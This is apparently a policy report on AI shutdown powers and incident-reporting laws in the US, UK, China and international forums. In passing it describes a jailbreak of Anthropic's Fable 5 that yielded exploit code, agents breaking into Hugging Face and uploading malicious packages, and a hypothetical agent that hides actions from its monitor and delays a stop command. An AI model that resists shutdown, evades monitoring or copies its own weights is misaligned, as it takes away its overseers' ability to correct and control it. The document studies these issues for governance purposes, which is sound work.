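The bill-tracking site LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go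 ahead without him. Doing so should be easier in a House with a Democratic majority, but the bill would lose the Republican author who might have helped it through the Senate and past the President.

### Stopping models before release

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, to speed up AI research, and to get into secured systems without permission.

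This definition would be hard to apply. A model's ability to resist shutdown depends on its surroundings as well as its skill. An agent with administrator rights might be able to block a stop command, while the same model running behind OpenAI's Control Room could not. If meeting any one criterion were enough, some current models might already count as superintelligent, since OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If a model had to meet all the criteria, a developer could argue that the ban excludes any model with a working off switch, however capable it is.

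Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, reportedly plans a related bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would prohibit models that can design more capable successors until federal safeguards exist, and would punish AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. If a stop control counts as a safeguard, an engineer who switched it off could face prosecution. Congress would need an exception for research, because companies remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

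An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to test advanced models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025. The bill names scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge, so it addresses concealment more directly than a kill switch does. But a scheming model may behave well during a test, so the programme would need other evidence too. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists two cosponsors and no step beyond referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

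All these bills lapse, like H.R. 9917, if Congress doesn't pass them before 3 January.

### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

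The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic put the consumer product "over safety". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed only minor, previously known flaws.

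At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available.

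Some accounts therefore describe an ordered shutdown and others a temporary restriction. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Legally, it required a licence for foreign access, but in practice it caused a worldwide shutdown. A rule about foreign access would do little about an agent that got out of control in a company's own tests, because it does not stop American staff from running the model internally. Still, the action shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours.

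### Whether the action was legal

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its goods or technology might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

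It is doubtful that either provision covers the use of a chatbot. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. Export rules have mostly covered transfers of such things. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already applied.

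Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. This seems a good reply, although distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code.

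Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some model answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool, could count as controlled technology. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. The letter also applied to every foreign national, while the rule on military intelligence concerns certain countries. The government's claim was strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights, who were a tiny share of the people affected.

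Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the court may never rule, and nobody knows whether the same method would survive a future challenge.

### Why it ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, but it no longer needed a licence to do so.

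By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter Reuters had seen, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

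The original danger was probably small. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extremely strong.

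Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the action and had not needed to. The government does not seem to have published any better evidence than a bypass that unlocked widely available abilities.

### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

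Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. Under it, developers could give officials access for up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose trusted partners for early access, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

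The order expressly does not create licensing or advance approval of models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes. It therefore gives officials a chance to find a dangerous model early, but no new power to stop it.

Kessler's testimony makes the framework look less voluntary. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, which it described as a short-term step. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight has good reason to volunteer, so the government gains much of the influence of a licensing system without having to publish any standards.

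The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is weaker still. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Associated Press and Forbes reports, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but there is no legal means of enforcing these promises. An auditor might notice that a company's stop control doesn't work, but nothing in these reports suggests that anyone outside the company could order the company to use it.

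### Who should hold the switch?

The June case is the best evidence critics have against a government-held off switch. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

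None of this proves retaliation. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a real bypass, and the government settled the dispute fairly quickly. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that security policy could leave frontier AI under the control of the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants to divide that power between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and third parties.

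The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards against abuse. Congress would receive every order within three days, and outside organisations could report concerns. But the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, and would have to publish only final orders. A company could lose a product for 18 days, as Anthropic did, before any court could review the order on ordinary grounds. Congress could let a judge examine a provisional order within a few days while the order stays in force, which would make abuse considerably harder with little loss of safety.

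Critics also doubt that officials would know enough to decide well. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and what would justify it. Paul has a similar worry and calls for more study. The June action supports these doubts, since a comparison with other models could have shown how little the bypass added. The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published assessment methods. Requiring the Secretary to publish them would be an easy improvement.

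Government orders can also be too slow. In June the government acted three days after the models' release, which is fast for a public authority, but an order would have come too late for the July break-in. An order is more useful when the company knows about a danger and decides to carry on.

Another objection is that attackers could target the switch. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares a mandatory kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that was built to let the US government read messages. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit it. The author admits that the comparison has limits, including that the government would hold no key of its own under H.R. 9917. An attacker who took over the control could still shut down a service that hospitals rely on, so companies would have to protect it well. But they also have to protect controls they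 build voluntarily, such as OpenAI's Control Room.

A switch may also lead regulators or customers to assume wrongly that any model with one is safe. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047 as a whole. This risk justifies testing the switch and keeping other safeguards, but it hardly justifies going without a switch.

The case for giving the government some authority is that a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to withdraw the model when officials asked. It may have been right to refuse, but it was judging a risk to others while its own revenue was at stake. Companies do sometimes withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Withdrawing a product already in use is harder, because the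 company loses existing income and breaks promises to paying customers.

Anthropic partly accepts this argument. In its statement on the June directive, it supported letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the conditions for using the power.

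Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for options between those two extremes. The FRONTIER Act would legally allow them, since the Secretary could restrict a single use or group of users. But Lutnick's letter also applied to only one group, and Anthropic still had to cut off everyone. For a partial order to work, Congress would have to combine the emergency power with a duty to build finer controls beforehand, like the one in H.R. 9917.

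## What have the United Kingdom, China and international bodies proposed?

In June 2026 a group of British MPs proposed a power over data centres, because British ministers have fewer AI developers to regulate than the American government does. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and most of the other models that British hospitals, banks and power companies use come from abroad. American measures are mostly aimed at developers, which makes sense because most of the leading Western developers are based in the United States.

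### A last-resort power over data centres

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the UK's only cross-sector cyber security rules. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to it with 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, which also backs the AI Kill Switch Act in Washington, worked with Sobel on the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

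The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, "direct the shutdown of" data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
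- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously.
- The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger covers both a criminal who uses an AI system to attack the power grid and an agent that does so unprompted, so a minister would not have to work out which was happening before acting. But a model that hindered its own shutdown would not satisfy the trigger unless it also put something important at risk.

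The clause also leaves out most internal testing. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the organisations that run essential services, can use it. The unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have counted, even if OpenAI had been running it in the UK.

Sobel's clause is more thorough about preparation than the American bills. It would have required regulations making data-centre operators install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a criminal offence. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before starting up again. The exercises are a particularly good idea, because an order can fail if nobody answers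 the phone or if the operator can't tell which machines to switch off.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If the minister used enforcement powers against an operator that seemed to be breaking the rules, such as closing its premises, the operator could have applied to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or ordered compensation. The clause doesn't provide for a court application against the original direction, so an operator that obeyed would presumably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

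ControlAI says the amendment could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. That description is generous, because the term appears in a list of topics for a six-monthly report to Parliament and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it. The clause also allowed ministers to create that power through regulations but did not require them to.

### What happened to it

The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026 along with many others. Sobel told MPs that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had said that two kinds of national emergency call for long-term planning, one involving climate and nature and the other AI and data centres (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)).

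MPs did not vote on Sobel's clause. They voted on three other amendments, on digital sovereignty, hostile states and fair trials, and the government defeated each by at least 84 votes. Given those margins, Sobel's clause would probably have been defeated too. The Bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

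The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, preferred to avoid rules for specific technologies where possible. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, acknowledged this argument when she decided not to press her own amendments, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026). The same argument would also apply to Sobel's clause, since a cyber attack can do the same damage whether or not AI is involved. But AI agents can also cause an emergency that nobody intended, in which case there may be no attacker to arrest or deter.

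Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected his amendment, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

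This answer is correct about a model hosted abroad, but it doesn't address the case the proposal was written for, a dangerous system running in a British data centre. A measure that works only within Britain can still be useful.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot raises a more practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. He argues that shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent, because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared systems. He would rather organisations know which credentials each agent holds and be able to revoke them one at a time. He also says no emergency power would have prevented Anthropic's breaches, or the upload of more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a software library, in May. Researchers attributed that upload to a swarm of OpenAI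 agents.

He is probably right about prevention, and revoking one agent's credentials is clearly the better first step. But a last-resort power is meant for cases where that step has failed or the operator refuses to take it.

### Data centres or developers?

The effect of a shutdown order depends on whether it goes to a data centre or to the model's developer. Suppose a British hospital uses an agent whose software runs in a data centre near London, while the model runs on its developer's servers in Virginia. A British order to the data centre could switch off the agent's software, but the model would keep serving other customers. An order to the developer could stop the model for everyone, if the developer obeyed a foreign government.

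The data centre that hosts a copy of an open-weight model can cut its power, but the developer can't. The minister would not need to know who had trained the model. Sobel's clause would therefore have covered a problem that H.R. 9917 does not address, though only for machines in the UK.

Data-centre orders are also less precise, because a company that rents out space and electricity may not know what its tenants are running and might have to disconnect a whole hall to stop one model. The clause allowed a direction against a single AI system, but that only helps if the operator can find the system.

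The Bill may already give ministers part of this power. Clause 43 lets them give directions to regulated organisations for national security purposes. In February, David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed adding an explicit power to make an organisation "remove, disable or modify" hardware or software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). He evidently thought the existing wording left that power in doubt. The law should be clear before a catastrophe, so that ministers can act without waiting for lawyers to settle the question.

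British MPs also worry about off switches controlled from abroad. In the June debate, Onwurah cited the US decision, made days earlier, to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5. Another committee chair described how Norway and Denmark discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China had kill switches. A British off switch would carry the same risk, which is a good reason for the secure channel in Sobel's clause.

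### The government's own plans

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Such a bill would be a more natural place for a duty on developers than a cyber security law. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed using the cyber bill to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed using it to create a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government has resisted a single regulator.

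On 12 October it announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill. It also said the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told AI companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

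The government went further a week later, on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, leaving the details to secondary legislation and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same clause. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

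This approach fills the gap left by the data-centre power because it applies to the company that made the model. Smith describes a power to inspect and test, but she mentions no power to order a shutdown. Ministers could still ask for tests of whether a developer can stop its own model.

Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such a wide power, and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models. She cites research by GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These delays are a real drawback, but the 7% rate under existing rules is weak evidence of how many more releases a new inspection power would affect. Her objection about scrutiny is more convincing. Sobel's clause set out a trigger, a deadline for reporting to Parliament and a role for the courts, and a government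 that wants broader powers over foreign companies could offer at least as many safeguards.

### China's binding rules and its guidance

China has had a legal power to suspend AI services since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, or if the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The regulator can also have technical measures taken against foreign services that break Chinese rules. The British government considers this kind of domestic blocking ineffective, and it has the same limit in China because it keeps Chinese users from reaching a model but does not shut the model down.

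The Measures deal mainly with content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore probably not cover a break-in by an unreleased model during a test, like the one at Hugging Face, although Chinese laws on hacking would still apply.

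In China, loss of control appears mostly in guidance. TC260, a national cyber security standards committee, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. This is unusually direct for an official document, and closer to the concerns behind the EU's Code of Practice than to the wording of most American laws. The framework is not a law, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

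China's national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks that officials should prepare for. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Both texts deal more with the government's own work than with how companies engineer their systems, so neither requires companies to build an off switch.

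The Chinese state could probably still stop a model faster than these texts suggest, because its regulators have wide discretion over domestic companies, which rarely challenge them in court. This discretion is useful in an emergency, but it leaves little protection against the political misuse that critics feared when the US government acted against Anthropic.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closest to an international agreement on stopping dangerous models. They don't require a "kill switch", although press reports described them as one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk stayed below them. In the extreme case, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model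 or system at all".

That promise covers what companies build and release, so a company could keep it without being able to stop a model that is already running. The commitments are also voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether the company has crossed them.

The signatories included companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, and their number later rose to 20. They were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments led to published frameworks, but several signatories are missing from METR's list.

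The promise to stop has held up less well. When Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause, it made an exception for cases where rivals are close behind, which the Seoul text does not allow. Anthropic could reply that it still assesses whether each model's risk is acceptable.

### Proposals for international red lines

Some scientists want governments to ban certain AI systems. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Another would rule out systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about such abilities, which is close to sandbagging, where a system hides what it can do.

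The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers' examples include a ban on self-replicating systems and a "termination principle", which would prohibit any system that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose meaningful control over it.

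The termination principle is the international proposal that deals most directly with shutdown. It resembles the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047, which applied only to copies the developer controls. The principle has no such limit, so a strict reading could forbid publishing the weights of any powerful model. Governments would have to decide whether they want that result, and several countries, including China and France, have companies that compete by publishing weights.

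The red line on copying has a different difficulty, which is that whether an agent crosses it depends on its permissions as much as on its intelligence. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its weights can copy them like any other file. A ban on giving agents unsupervised access to their own weights would be easier to check than a ban on the ability to copy them.

Governments do not appear to have agreed on red lines, and a treaty is very unlikely before the deadline, which is less than four weeks away. The proposals may still be a useful starting point for national laws because they name specific behaviour instead of a general level of risk.

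### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The US said both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it, Reuters reported. The difference may be a matter of diplomatic pride, but it could also affect the agenda. Discussions of superintelligence would naturally turn to loss of control, while discussions of AI in general could focus on chips and trade.

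The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether it took place.

Such a channel would be most useful when one country's agents break into systems in the other, or when someone runs stolen weights across the border. A quick message could lead the other government to switch off the machines, and might keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and a hotline would not have shortened the week OpenAI took after the Hugging Face attack to establish that its own agents were involved.

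### How the approaches compare

| Measure | Whom it controls | Trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Data-centre operators | A compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | None; the Commons passed the Bill without it |
| UK government's October clause | AI developers, including foreign ones | Supplying a regulated organisation; allows inspection and testing | Proposed; details left to secondary legislation |
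| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Binding since August 2023 |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Developers and users of AI | None fixed; lists loss of control as a risk | Guidance |
| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | Risk above a threshold that each company sets | Voluntary |
| Red-line proposals | Governments, and developers through them | Self-replication, or a system that people cannot terminate | None; calls for a future agreement |
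| US-China channel | The two governments | An AI incident | Political agreement; no power to stop a model |

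## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Governments learn about most AI incidents from the companies whose models caused them, so regulators and hotlines between governments depend largely on what those companies report, voluntarily or by law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted reporting duties for frontier models, but most apply only after someone has been harmed. The state laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is harmed. None of the duties clearly covers a model that openly delays a stop command without harming anyone.

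### Who has to report what

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets fixed reporting deadlines for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but it will matter mainly from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply.

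The voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category is the most useful addition because it includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere, neither of which is on the Act's own list.

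In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

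New York's amended RAISE Act has the same wording on deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's definitions closely match those of the other two states, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
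|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Serious harm, as the Act defines it | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | Officials must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same | Authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The same | Set by each member state |
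| Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The same | None of its own |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Exempt from the public records law | $1 million per violation |
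| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely matches California's | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The department may pass reports on | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Closely matches California's | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Confidential channels for employees who raise concerns | $1 million, then $3 million |

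If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority. In California, every developer above the computing threshold has to report, but the state can fine only those with revenue above $500 million. New York's reporting duty also applies regardless of revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

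How strict a 72-hour deadline is depends on when the clock starts. Under New York's original act, it started when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul then agreed on amendments with the legislature. Under her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the clock starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigated for three weeks before making that determination would be on time under the memo's version but probably late under the original. In Illinois, the clock starts when the company learns of the incident, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

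California's report form has to cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. New York's form covers the same points, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A company could file a complete report without mentioning how it stopped the model or how long that took. Asking for both would take companies almost no extra effort and would show regulators how well shutdown controls work in practice.

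### Loss of control and deception

California's SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The law does not define "loss of control", and experts disagree about when to use the term. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to describing it as a "loss of human control". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the model had been told to do, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The dispute makes little difference to reporting in California, because companies owe no report under this provision unless someone is killed or injured.

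SB 53 has a more serious gap on stolen weights, because a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model to California until someone is killed or injured. By then, copies could be running on rented machines in several countries. The Code gives a signatory five days to report such a theft. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers already has a wider definition of an incident that includes thefts causing property damage, and legislators could start by copying it into the reporting duty.

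Deception is the only reporting trigger in state law that requires no harm, but the behaviour must show a materially higher risk of a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. The developer judges this itself, and a company that would rather not report can usually find a reason to think the risk was lower.

SB 53 excludes incidents during evaluations only for the deception trigger, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exclusion more broadly, as limiting the law's duties to incidents outside an evaluation. Apollo Research's tests for deception would qualify for the exclusion, which is sensible, since a laboratory shouldn't have to file a report every time such a test elicits deception. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, probably would not qualify. If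 an agent deceived its developer during a hacking test, and this raised catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it.

### A hidden agent and a late stop

Suppose a developer has deployed a coding agent. On Monday, 1 March 2027, the agent starts hiding some of its actions from the developer's monitor. On Thursday an engineer notices and gives a stop command, but the agent takes 20 minutes longer than it should to comply. The incident causes no injuries or damage.

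In the EU, the developer does not have to report the incident under Article 55, because none of the listed harms has occurred. The Code would require a report only if the hidden actions amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 73 would not apply either, since a coding agent is not usually a high-risk system. A hiring agent might be treated differently once the high-risk rules apply. Separate provisions of the Act require a provider to inform the authorities when a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even before any harm occurs. An agent that hid how it was rejecting applicants might well present such a risk.

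In the three states, the 20-minute delay alone would not have to be reported, because delaying a command isn't deception and loss of control counts only if it leads to injury. For the same reasons, an agent that openly ignored the stop command for a week would not have to be reported either. The pending AI Kill Switch Act might cover the delay, in which case a report would be due within 15 days.

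The three days of hiding could count, depending on what the agent was doing. The table gives four possibilities.

| What the agent was hiding | California, New York and Illinois | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes to files in its own task | No report | No report |
| Collecting passwords for a power grid's control systems | Probably reportable, because a catastrophic attack has become more likely | Reportable if this counts as a serious breach |
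| A break-in at another company that did little damage | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Copying its own weights to an outside machine | Reportable if the developer judges that this materially raised catastrophic risk | Reportable |

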